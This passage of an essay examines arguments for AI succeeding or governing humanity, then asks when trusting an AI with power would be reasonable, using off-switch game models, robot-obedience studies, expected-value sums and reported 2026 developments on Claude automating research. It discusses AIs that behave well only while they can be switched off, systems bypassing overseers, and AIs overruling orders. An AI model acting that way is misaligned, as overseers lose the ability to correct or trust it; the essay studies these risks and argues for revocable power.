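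It is hard to see how succession could be both voluntary and inevitable. Sutton might mean that nobody should have to merge with a machine. But if power goes to the most intelligent, people who refused to merge would still be ruled by those who had. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals benefit one another. That would be a good answer to this problem if the machines continued to gain something from people.

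### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that people should bring about their own replacement even if they could prevent it. His argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and bias.
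3. The Earth's limited resources would support much better lives if they went to these creatures instead of humans.
4. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so at comparatively low cost to themselves, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out without great cost to the people alive at the time.

He concludes that humanity should then engineer its own extinction, either by having artificial offspring or by making each generation much smaller than the last. He rejects force and does not think anyone should lose the right to have children. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing", but doesn't claim it is a duty.

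Shiller assumes the first two premises and focuses mostly on the fourth. Suppose a government burns cheap coal for a century. The policy affects where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. The people who suffer from the heat in 2200 would not have existed under another policy. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say the policy harmed them, yet most people think it was wrong. Shiller infers that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. He thinks that if it is wrong to choose a much worse-off generation for a small benefit to ourselves, we should also choose a much better-off one at a small sacrifice.

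He adds that nearly every large policy will have both good and bad effects on the distant future. If only the bad effects counted, hardly any policy would be permissible, so the good ones must count too.

A critic can accept both points and still reject the fourth premise. Suppose people would have a well-being of 60 out of 100 without the coal policy and 30 with it, and artificial creatures would have 90. Someone who thinks each generation owes the next a decent life, say a score of 50, can condemn the coal policy without accepting that we must replace humans with something better. A policy's good effects still count on this view, because they can bring a generation up to 50. Shiller would probably ask why improvement should stop mattering at 50 and not at 80. That is a fair question, but parents face a similar one, and few conclude that they must have the best possible child.

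The fifth premise may be the weakest. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine knowing that they would live a normal lifespan but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after they died. Much of what people do, such as seeking a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless. If people's lives get some of their meaning from those who come after them, extinction would greatly harm the last generations.

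Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Danaher gives this some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, arguing that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives would continue after our deaths. How much meaning they could add depends on what they are like. They might still read a novelist's books, for example, but would have little use for a cancer researcher's work if they had no cells.

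Shiller's refusal to use force also makes full replacement unlikely. If 99 per cent of 8 billion people chose artificial offspring and the other 1 per cent kept having children, 80 million people would remain. If their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be 8 billion humans again in about 460 years. Extinction would therefore happen only if almost everyone in each generation agreed to it.

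He considers several other objections. One is that struggle and failure make life valuable. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures struggles too, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Another is that people should improve themselves instead. He replies that starting afresh would be easier than repairing an evolved body, and that humans would still need a lot of land and food. A third is that humans are valuable because they add diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain. He concedes a lot with that last point, because humanity would not be extinct if those communities remained.

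Shiller thinks it about equally plausible that artificial creatures should replace all animals on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals. He accepts that some readers will find his conclusion so unacceptable that they decide one of his assumptions must be false. They could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could ever recognise them, claim that humans have some irreplaceable value, or hold that we owe little to future generations. He finds the doubt about recognising artificial minds very reasonable, but warns that if science later removes it, the moral question will still be unanswered.

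### Which successors would be good enough

Shiller can assume that the successors would be wise and happy, but people who built them would need a way to tell whether they were. The writer Daniel Faggella uses "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. His main criteria are that it is conscious and that it can keep developing new abilities and kinds of experience, which he calls autopoiesis. *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella's interview with Sutton, is part of a series in which he asks researchers how they would define such a successor.

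*Alignment and succession* criticises definitions of this kind because they give absurd results at the extreme. For example, if complexity is what makes things valuable, the best universe might be one full of random noise. According to the essay, "potentia", Faggella's word for what is ultimately valuable, only hides the problem. The essay also illustrates how successionists in general reason with the example of someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener than real ones. A reader replied that a thoughtful improver would not use plastic. He imagined trees as tall as redwoods, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, plenty of wolves and bears that never attacked people, and no mosquitoes.

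The reader's forest does sound better than most real ones. But people can judge it because they know what they like about forests, and they could replant the old kind if they were wrong. They know much less about what makes a whole civilisation valuable, and losing humanity could not be undone.

Christiano proposed a stricter test. He would call an unaligned AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing and an aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so the successor would have to be worth at least 90. In 2018 he guessed, very uncertainly, that unaligned AIs pursuing their own purposes would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align them. He thought further reflection might reduce this estimate to nothing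 or raise it above 90 per cent.

Christiano also separated whether an AI deserves kindness from whether people should be glad if it gets what it wants. A prisoner, for example, deserves decent treatment even if it would be terrible for him to achieve his aims. Christiano feared that people would confuse the two questions, especially once companies could build AIs that seemed more sympathetic than humans. He thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors. If a civilisation of digital beings had evolved much as humans did, people would have little reason to think it worse than their own, and might want to treat it as they would want to be treated in its place. But he preferred an aligned AI, because people could then keep thinking about what they wanted before doing anything irreversible.

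*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more optimistic. It points out that people get real satisfaction from luxury watches, although wanting one is fairly arbitrary, and that an AI might likewise get real satisfaction from making paperclips. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even an unaligned AI would probably share many human ideas about what is valuable. People with an aligned AI might mostly use it to make themselves and their families richer. The post concludes that for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total amount of well-being, alignment work might be roughly neutral. Christiano was more doubtful because he thought valuable experiences were unlikely to occur in large amounts unless someone tried to create them.

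### Whether anyone would be there

All these arguments fail if the successors feel nothing, because a galaxy of unfeeling machines would be no better for anyone than an empty one, however brilliant their work. In *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander worries that AIs might not be conscious, might merge into one mind instead of living as individuals, or might have no interest in art, philosophy or love.

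*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that consciousness is probably not rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both, it may tend to appear in any sufficiently sophisticated mind. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a computer might process information the same way. Shiller adds that if artificial neurons could do everything real ones do, a creature made of them would act just as we do, and there would be considerable pressure to believe it had experiences.

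But evolution is a different process from training a model on human text. When an octopus nurses an injured arm, that is some evidence that it feels pain, because it didn't learn the behavior from human descriptions of pain. A chatbot trained on millions of such descriptions could produce another one whether or not it felt anything, so current systems' reports about themselves are weak evidence for or against their having feelings.

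Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that AI successors would be conscious, and that their future would then be five times as valuable as a human one. Replacing humanity would have four times the expected value of keeping it, so someone who cared only about expected value would do it and accept a 20 per cent chance that nobody would ever feel anything again. Many people would find that reckless. The universe would still be there in a few centuries, so humanity could also wait for the science of consciousness to improve.

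### The claims of people already alive

If AI could cure diseases and ageing, however, people would die while waiting for it. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares the total utilitarian view with one that gives priority to people who already exist or soon will, and another that gives priority to the survival of the human species. The last two can favour opposite choices. If delaying a cure for ageing by a century reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the delay would save about 80 million of today's 8 billion people on average, but nearly all 8 billion would die of other causes while they waited. Somebody who cared only about the living would refuse the delay, while somebody who cared mainly about the species might accept it.

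Living people have a strong claim against any replacement that kills them. They would lose their lives and everything they hoped to do, whereas an AI that nobody ever builds never exists to lose anything. Successionists who accept only voluntary change agree that living people should not be harmed.

This objection also applies to unconceived human children. They don't exist either, so if possible AIs have no claim to be created, neither do those children. The claims of the living therefore can't show that the next generation ought to be human, unless the living want it to be. Kulveit makes roughly this point when he says that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that successionism could overcome their wishes only by force or trickery. He also thinks that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all potential future humans, or against what their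 ancestors would have wanted. That argument is harder to defend, because ancestors also wanted many things that their descendants were right to abandon.

### Taking humanity's side

People who want the future to be human for its own sake are accused of speciesism, a word that the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 for prejudice in favour of one's own species. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a speciesist for worrying about what AI would do to humanity. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes the same accusation against people who value the human species itself as well as the individuals in it, because their view rules out in advance that an AI civilisation could be equally valuable.

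The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought humans are important to humans and saw nothing wrong with that. He denied that they are important to the universe, because he thought it has no point of view. He also thought it was misleading to compare this preference to racism. Racists have usually felt a need to cite some further supposed fact about the people they mistreat, such as low intelligence, but Williams thought the fact that a stranger is human is reason enough to pull her out of a river.

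Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" Critics can answer that the same question sounds much worse from someone defending his race or class. Williams has shown that loyalty to humanity is normal and coherent, but this doesn't show that it is justified, because a prejudice can also be normal and coherent.

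Alexander would feel some resistance to AIs replacing us even if they turned out to be conscious individuals who loved art, much as people would want to resist an alien fleet that came to take the Earth, however cultured the aliens were. Part of this reaction may come from the value of deterrence, since people who always fight back are less likely to be attacked, but that reason would not apply if there were only ever one fleet and nothing could deter it. Alexander's case is stronger than the example suggests, because humans would have to build the AIs themselves, and people who would feel obliged to make room for aliens in distress need not feel obliged to create some.

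Dean Ball calls his version of this loyalty "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient, he argued in an October lecture that humanity's history of building societies and civilisation justifies its continued control over events. In his view, AIs may join the conversation, but it must remain a human one. The Salient shares his conclusion but thinks he gave no positive account of why humans matter. It says his hopes for the future seemed limited to people knowing more and asking bolder questions, and complains that he values human activity because it is human, not because there is anything good about it. The Salient would instead base humanism on people's capacity for virtue and freedom, and suspects that Ball avoids this because a company can't easily tell its customers how to live.

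The Salient's criticism is only partly fair. People may not have to prove they are virtuous to keep their civilisation, just as a woman doesn't have to prove she has good taste to keep her house. Basing humanity's claim on virtue would also be risky, because a more virtuous AI would then have a better claim. But Ball's appeal to history has a similar weakness. If building a civilisation gives someone a right to run it, AI systems that built most of the next century's cities would acquire that right too.

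*Alignment and succession* recommends "territoriality", the idea that people may protect their share of the universe without first proving that they deserve it. One reader objected that AIs could claim the same right and take everything. Another felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation, because both would be about equally unlike him.

Partiality within a family suggests a reasonable limit on favoring humans. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, and may leave her their house, but they may not kill the stranger's child to give their own a bigger garden. Similarly, it is probably acceptable to prefer human descendants to artificial ones when deciding whom to bring into existence. If conscious AIs already exist, that preference would not entitle people to treat them however they like. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What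 is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's argument that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and someone who wants humans to inherit the future can agree with him.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores this middle ground in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024). He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living gently among grizzly bears in Alaska before one killed and ate him. Carlsmith wants people to approach AIs with some of Treadwell's gentleness while remembering that they may be dangerous. He also thinks the usual reasoning behind fear of unaligned AI applies to other humans more than people realise. If a slight difference in values could make a future controlled by a superintelligence worthless to us, a future controlled by other humans might be worthless to us too, because their values also differ from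 ours. In response, he takes seriously the norms that let people with different values live together, such as tolerance, fair bargaining and respect for boundaries, and asks how far these should extend to AIs.

If Carlsmith is right, whether humans inherit the future is less closely connected to whether that future is good than Ball and Williams might like. For example, if one human family owned every galaxy, the species would survive, but nearly everyone alive today would be excluded.

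### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay explains why it might spread whether or not it is true. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will make their skills obsolete, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. These thoughts conflict, so an idea that reconciled them would be attractive. If AIs are humanity's worthy heirs, as successionism claims, then the people who build them are heroes, the future will be good, and nobody needs to feel guilty.

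Kulveit expects such an ideology to combine ideas that are already popular, such as shame about how people treat animals and nature, opposition to racism, and a belief that history moves in one direction. AI systems may spread it too. Users may give more time and protection to a chatbot that persuades them it is conscious, and so keep that kind of chatbot going. He warns against mistaking the ideology's spread for moral progress, because an AI can become better at persuading people without learning anything new about ethics.

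*Alignment and succession* offers a more cultural explanation. It suggests that San Francisco makes people look bad and machines look good, because driverless cars glide past human misery on the pavements. It also suggests that people who grew up loving mathematics may come to trust anything abstract and elegant over anything human.

Kulveit accepts that these explanations don't show that successionists are wrong. Opponents of succession have motives too, including a fear of death and a wish to feel important, and these could explain their view just as neatly. Still, the explanations give readers a reason to be careful with a conclusion that suits the people reaching it. They apply better to an engineer who needs to justify his job than to Shiller, whose conclusion mostly brings him trouble.

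Kulveit also says that successionist arguments often move from claiming that some form of succession might one day be desirable to claiming that whichever form is coming will be good. Shiller's argument concerns creatures that people have carefully designed to live excellent lives, so it does not support replacing humans with whatever systems a few companies happen to build first in a race.

### Rule without replacement, and replacement without rule

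A person can want an AI to govern and still want those it governs to be human. She might favour AI rule because she thinks it would keep humanity alive for a million years, while human governments with nuclear weapons might not. *Alignment and succession* treats it as entirely reasonable that incorruptible AI might one day allow quite different forms of government, but still rejects a future without people.

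Accepting replacement doesn't commit anyone to rule by AI either. Under Shiller's proposal, humans could decide how to design their successors, how quickly to make room for them, and whether to stop. Humans could keep the final say until the last few of them died. Kulveit, who opposes any replacement in the foreseeable future, allows that a much wiser humanity might choose some form of handover after long reflection.

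In practice, though, either could lead to the other. An AI government that did not care whether people had children might let the human population dwindle. Conversely, if a country gave artificial citizens the vote and after a century they outnumbered humans a hundred to one, humans would have lost collective control through ordinary elections, without handing it over. Humans could prevent this by refusing artificial citizens the vote, but if those citizens were conscious and as capable as humans, humans would be ruling them much as colonial governments ruled their subjects.

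## When it would be reasonable to trust an AI with power

Someone who thinks an AI could rightly govern or replace people still needs a reason to trust the particular AI. People usually trust a surgeon because other surgeons have examined her. Nobody could examine a superintelligence that way, because it would understand more than its examiners. Even if its proofs and flood forecasts were correct, they would learn little from them about what it would do once nobody could stop it, which is what they most need to know.

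A long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems, because a system whose aims people would hate might understand its position well enough to behave perfectly for as long as they could switch it off. Suppose people think there is an 80 per cent chance that a system is trustworthy. If an untrustworthy system had a 10 per cent chance of giving itself away each year, ten faultless years should raise that figure to about 92 per cent. If it would never give itself away while people could still stop it, the figure should stay at 80 per cent however many faultless years pass.

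Employers have a similar problem with a treasurer who may be honest only because he expects an audit. They can still employ him because the audits continue and he can't stop the police from arresting him if he steals. People could trust an AI much more easily under the same conditions, but it would have to let them correct it even when it calculated that going ahead was better.

### The off-switch game

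In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, even if it has no survival instinct. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee can't do so if somebody has switched it off.

In the game, a robot is considering an action that would affect a person. Its goal is to do what is good for her, but it isn't sure whether the action would be good for her. It can act without giving her a chance to intervene. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to her. Or it can tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

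Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and she always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. Waiting is worth 5 if she errs one time in ten, but only 1 if she decides by tossing a coin, in which case the robot would do better to ignore her.

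Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by letting a person who always judges correctly decide whether to switch it off, and that it gains if it is uncertain whether its planned action would be good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information, because they would switch it off only if the action were bad. A power cut would also stop the robot but would tell it nothing about the action, so a robot that treated people's decisions as random events, like power cuts, would have no reason to wait for them.

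The robot also needs to doubt its own judgement. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, waiting is worthwhile only if the person errs less often than the robot would by acting on its best guess. A robot that is 95 per cent sure the action is good should wait only for somebody who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show him an off switch. Someone who favours AI rule might think that adults would be about as unable to judge a superintelligence as the toddler is to judge the car.

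Higher stakes can change the answer considerably. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that an action is worth +10, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −500. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.9. Waiting for the decision of a person who errs with probability e has an expected value of 9.9 − 14.9e, so the robot should consult anyone who errs less than about a third of the time. People can therefore be much worse judges than an AI and still be worth consulting before a potentially disastrous action, as long as they are reasonably good at recognising the disaster.

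Designers can't make a machine safe simply by making it doubt everything. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More doubt gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a system that sets eight thousand budget lines would.

The game leaves out most of what would make a superintelligence hard to trust. It assumes that the robot's goal is the person's good. An AI whose only goal was to count grains of sand would learn nothing useful from the person's objections, and would wait for her permission only if it couldn't get around her. People would also have to know that the AI had the right goal and the right amount of doubt. They can't tell this from its willingness to wait while they can still stop it.

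The person in the basic game also knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the players can't observe everything. Suppose a budget system has readings that show a bridge is about to fail, and councillors who haven't seen them would veto the repair as a waste of money. A system that cared about residents would then have a reason to bypass the councillors, even if they were careful and intelligent. Showing them the readings would help only if they, or an engineer they trusted, could interpret the data.

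An AI may also affect how often people make mistakes. Shaw and Nave's participants followed correct advice about 93 per cent of the time and faulty advice about 80 per cent of the time. If the person in the game approved good and bad actions at those rates, waiting would be worth about 2.4, compared with 2 for acting at once, so her review would add little. Mowshowitz thinks AI persuasion improved little in 2026 compared with other abilities, partly because developers try to avoid it, so the problem may be growing more slowly than one might fear.

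Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note as a limitation that the robot can learn what is good only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide. It might also become so sure of what people want that it no longer had any reason to wait for them, which AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and criticises the original assumptions about both as unrealistic. But even with a more general solution to the game, people would still need another way to find out whether they are dealing with a robot of this kind.

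### When a machine should disobey

The robot in the off-switch game makes one decision, but the robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) receives a series of orders and can use them to work out what a person wants.

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person who gives the orders. Milli and colleagues proved that an ideal robot would do better whenever that person is not perfectly rational. Suppose a council approves new bus routes every year and nearly always has them serve the hospital. After some years, an AI carrying out its orders could infer that access to the hospital matters, and refuse an order that cut it off by mistake. The ideal robot eventually follows only the right orders. It gains most from disobeying people who make many mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are a less reliable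 guide.

These proofs assume that the robot knows what sorts of things people might care about. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that chose among ten actions at each step and whose model left out some of the features that mattered to the person. The robot obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still eventually learned to do as well as possible.

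A serious worry for a city is that an AI's model will leave out something residents value. A budget system might have no measure of the friendships that pensioners keep up at a library. It would then treat the council's order to reopen the branch as a mistake, and might confidently overrule it.

Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted for ten orders in their simulation. It also checks how often it would have followed an order if that order had been its only evidence about the person. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. This robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and equally well when it wasn't.

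They concluded that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience until then. That seems sensible, though it leaves open how anyone would know when to make the change. The check also works only if people's orders express what they want. If councillors adopt the system's own draft by a show of hands, the system learns nothing about what they want, and it passes the check easily because it is following its own proposal.

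### The value of waiting

If an AI defers to people, it can make many mistakes without doing lasting harm. People who hand over power irrevocably have to be right the first time, so it may be worth waiting even if the handover already looks attractive.

Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that an AI is trustworthy, and that an irrevocable handover is worth +100 if it is and −100 if it isn't. Human rule is worth 40. Handing over now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, so it is better than never handing over. But suppose people could wait for a test that catches 90 per cent of untrustworthy systems and never rejects a trustworthy one, and that waiting reduces the value of every outcome by 5. There is then a 0.8 probability that the AI is trustworthy and passes, a 0.02 probability that it is untrustworthy and passes, and a 0.18 probability that it fails and people go on governing themselves.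 Waiting is worth 80 − 2 + 7.2 − 5 = 80.2, which is more than handing over now.

If the test catches nothing, waiting is worth 55, because people lose 5 to the delay and then do what they would have done anyway. Each percentage point of bad systems that the test catches adds 0.28, so the test has to catch only about 18 per cent of them to justify the delay. A fairly poor test would therefore be good enough, provided it worked at all on a system clever enough to recognise the test.

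The greater danger is a useless test that people believe in. A bad permanent ruler might be worth −1,000, since its rule could last as long as civilisation does. Handing over control without a test would then be worth −120, and people should refuse. If a test caught 90 per cent of bad systems, waiting and handing over to a system that passed would be worth 62.2, which is better than human rule. If the test caught nothing, people who relied on it would take a gamble worth −125 while feeling 98 per cent sure that they had chosen well.

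Waiting is valuable here mainly because the handover is irrevocable. In the original example, if people could take power back from a bad system and go on governing themselves after losing 10, trying it immediately would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 86, more than the 80.2 from waiting for the test. But they would have to notice that the system was bad while they could still remove it.

The fixed probability of 0.8 is also artificial. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, and is not set in advance like the odds of a dice roll. If developers used the delay to raise the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, waiting for the test would be worth 87.6.

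However, a fixed penalty of 5 for waiting may understate the dangers of delay. During the wait, there could be a war or an engineered pandemic that a trustworthy AI in charge might have prevented. If such a disaster were as bad as an untrustworthy ruler, at −100, and had a probability of about 11 per cent during the wait, waiting would be no better than handing over control at once.

A careful developer might also fall behind a reckless one. Babu (2026), in *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve*, reports that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but warned that a poorly coordinated slowdown could make everyone less safe if less cautious developers kept going. Anthropic thought a pause by one company would mostly change who led. It gives a similar reason for not promising to pause alone in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules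 for managing dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this an excuse for keeping pace with rivals even when a release would be unsafe. Any developer can make the same argument about its rivals, so the argument can't show which developer is careful.

These arguments against slowing AI development have much less force against postponing a handover. A country can use AI to design vaccines and look for new viruses while its people keep the final say. By postponing the handover, it gives up only the added benefit of letting the AI decide alone rather than help people decide. That benefit might be small in most years. It could be very large in a crisis that moved too fast for people to follow, such as a war between automated armies, but people would then have hardly any time to test the system before relying on it.

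### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic's AI, Claude, was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February, according to company figures reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company. People can't check everything that so many agents do, so the company needs automated monitoring as well to catch misbehaviour.

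Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's concern that the rare misalignment in today's models could "compound as the models build their successors". If each generation had a 98 per cent chance of passing on the right aims to the next, the chance that those aims survived would be about 82 per cent after ten generations and 67 per cent after twenty. People could check every new model and correct any errors, but their tests would have to improve as quickly as the models did.

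According to Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its most concrete tests of AI research ability no longer registered improvements in its models. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low but was less confident about how much AI was speeding up the work. Those tests measure ability, which is probably easier to measure than trustworthiness.

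AI systems may not yet be good judges of safety research. Mowshowitz describes TASTE, a benchmark Anthropic uses to measure a model's taste in such research. With one shortcut removed, scores have been falling over time, and some are now worse than chance. He suggests some answers may be matters of opinion, so this is weak evidence. But it would be unwise to let a system with bad taste in safety research design the test for whether it should be given power.

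In November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it didn't expect to be able to safely use Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that no current model had crossed the company's threshold for sharply accelerated progress, but the company thought a future model might soon do so. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't always noticed accelerations immediately.

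At the end of the month, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Any new model that advances the frontier must now wait 14 days before it helps with research on future models, except for safety work, and he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. How much good the wait does depends on what people can find out in that time, and a longer one only adds delay if they have no test that would catch an untrustworthy model.

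A company's statements about its own products need careful reading, because warnings in a share filing help protect it from lawsuits, and a developer that stresses how powerful its models are may also be advertising them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October version of the filing as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The six-week delay counts somewhat against these criticisms, since it set Anthropic back in a close race, but six weeks is a short time to learn whether a model is trustworthy.

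The November filing is still useful evidence about a handover. Anthropic knows Claude better than anyone else does and would profit from trusting it more. If Anthropic doesn't think Claude can safely build the next Claude without people supervising and understanding the work, outsiders have little reason to think Claude could safely govern a country without people doing the same.

### Positions on when to defer

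Anthropic takes a similar position on power in general in Claude's constitution, a January 2026 document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it considers giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid taking that step for now wherever possible.

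Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident that doing so would be right. Claude might have good evidence that it is right, but people wouldn't have the same evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude anyway. This goes further than the off-switch game, in which the robot defers only because it is unsure. An AI that followed the constitution would defer even if it had no doubts left, which would avoid the problem of fully updated deference. The drawback, which Milli and colleagues identified, is that people would sometimes stop an AI that was right. That seems acceptable while nobody can tell a trustworthy AI from a good imitation. The constitution doesn't specify what evidence would justify giving an AI irrevocable power later.

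Some researchers want people to stay in charge of AI systems more capable than themselves. Jan Leike has disavowed a handover. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, has a more detailed proposal, which the newsletter thezvi summarises. People would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks that on the present path this will fail and people will quickly lose control, so somebody would have to cap the rate of progress. He doesn't know a good way to do that.

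Barak's proposal also requires people to know which systems are aligned. If a misaligned system passed as aligned, people would be using it to guard the others. Using several monitors would help only if they had not all learned the same faults from the same training.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has warned about the risks of handing AI development over to AI. It wants governments to quickly get a much clearer view of the process, through reports on how much of it companies have automated. Such reports would show how much people already trust an AI system, though not whether that trust is justified.

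Mowshowitz thinks that none of this amounts to a plan. He writes in thezvi that most companies and their leaders know a handover is unpopular and not a good solution, but have nothing better. They talk about doing something democratic and hope to work out the details later, with help from wiser AI. He considers Barak's post excellent of its kind but thinks it also lacks a plan, because it amounts to improving today's methods bit by bit and hoping for slower progress. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom he quotes, suggests that even a plan might not hold, because it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations succeed by giving more and more of themselves to AI.

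The charge is fair about the long term but too strong about the next few years. While nobody can verify an AI's aims, it would be reasonable to keep power revocable, make AI systems defer and slow down while tests improve, even if this plan doesn't say what should follow. Amodei's speed limit would supply part of what Barak's proposal lacks. Amodei still thinks stopping altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he expects great benefits from it.

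Someone would also need to enforce a speed limit. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

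## Safeguards that would keep a handover acceptable

An official who limits the speed of AI development must be able to stop a company that ignores the limit, but after a handover, people would want to limit a ruler more powerful than they were. Even if the AI were trustworthy and nearly everyone in a country had agreed to let it govern, they might still want a charter that limits what it may do, because they couldn't be sure it was trustworthy and many of them would not want to live at its mercy, however kind it was.

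Any such charter faces a commitment problem. A promise is unreliable if the party making it may later prefer to break it and nobody will be able to stop them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains why people and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other. A court can make a miller deliver flour because the court is stronger than the miller, but if an AI overthrew humanity in breach of a contract, no working court would be left to hear the case. The paper also warns that a side losing its lead may attack early because it expects to have to make large concessions later. In a handover, people would give up their lead on purpose, so they would need to know beforehand what would make the AI keep its promises.

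### Six promises

The simplest safeguard is a trial period, after which people can take control back. This addresses the worry that people have misjudged the AI, but only if they can dismiss it as easily in the last week as in the first. A charter could make the AI's authority lapse after five years unless voters renewed it. An AI that ran the army and the payment systems could ignore that deadline, so practical measures would matter more. Power stations might accept commands from the AI only while human officials kept renewing its access codes. The country could also run itself without the AI for two weeks every year. If the hospitals could not cope, people would learn that they could not yet use their right to take control back, while they still had time to train more doctors. The drill would be expensive and inconvenient, though, and after twenty good years people would be tempted to cancel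 it.

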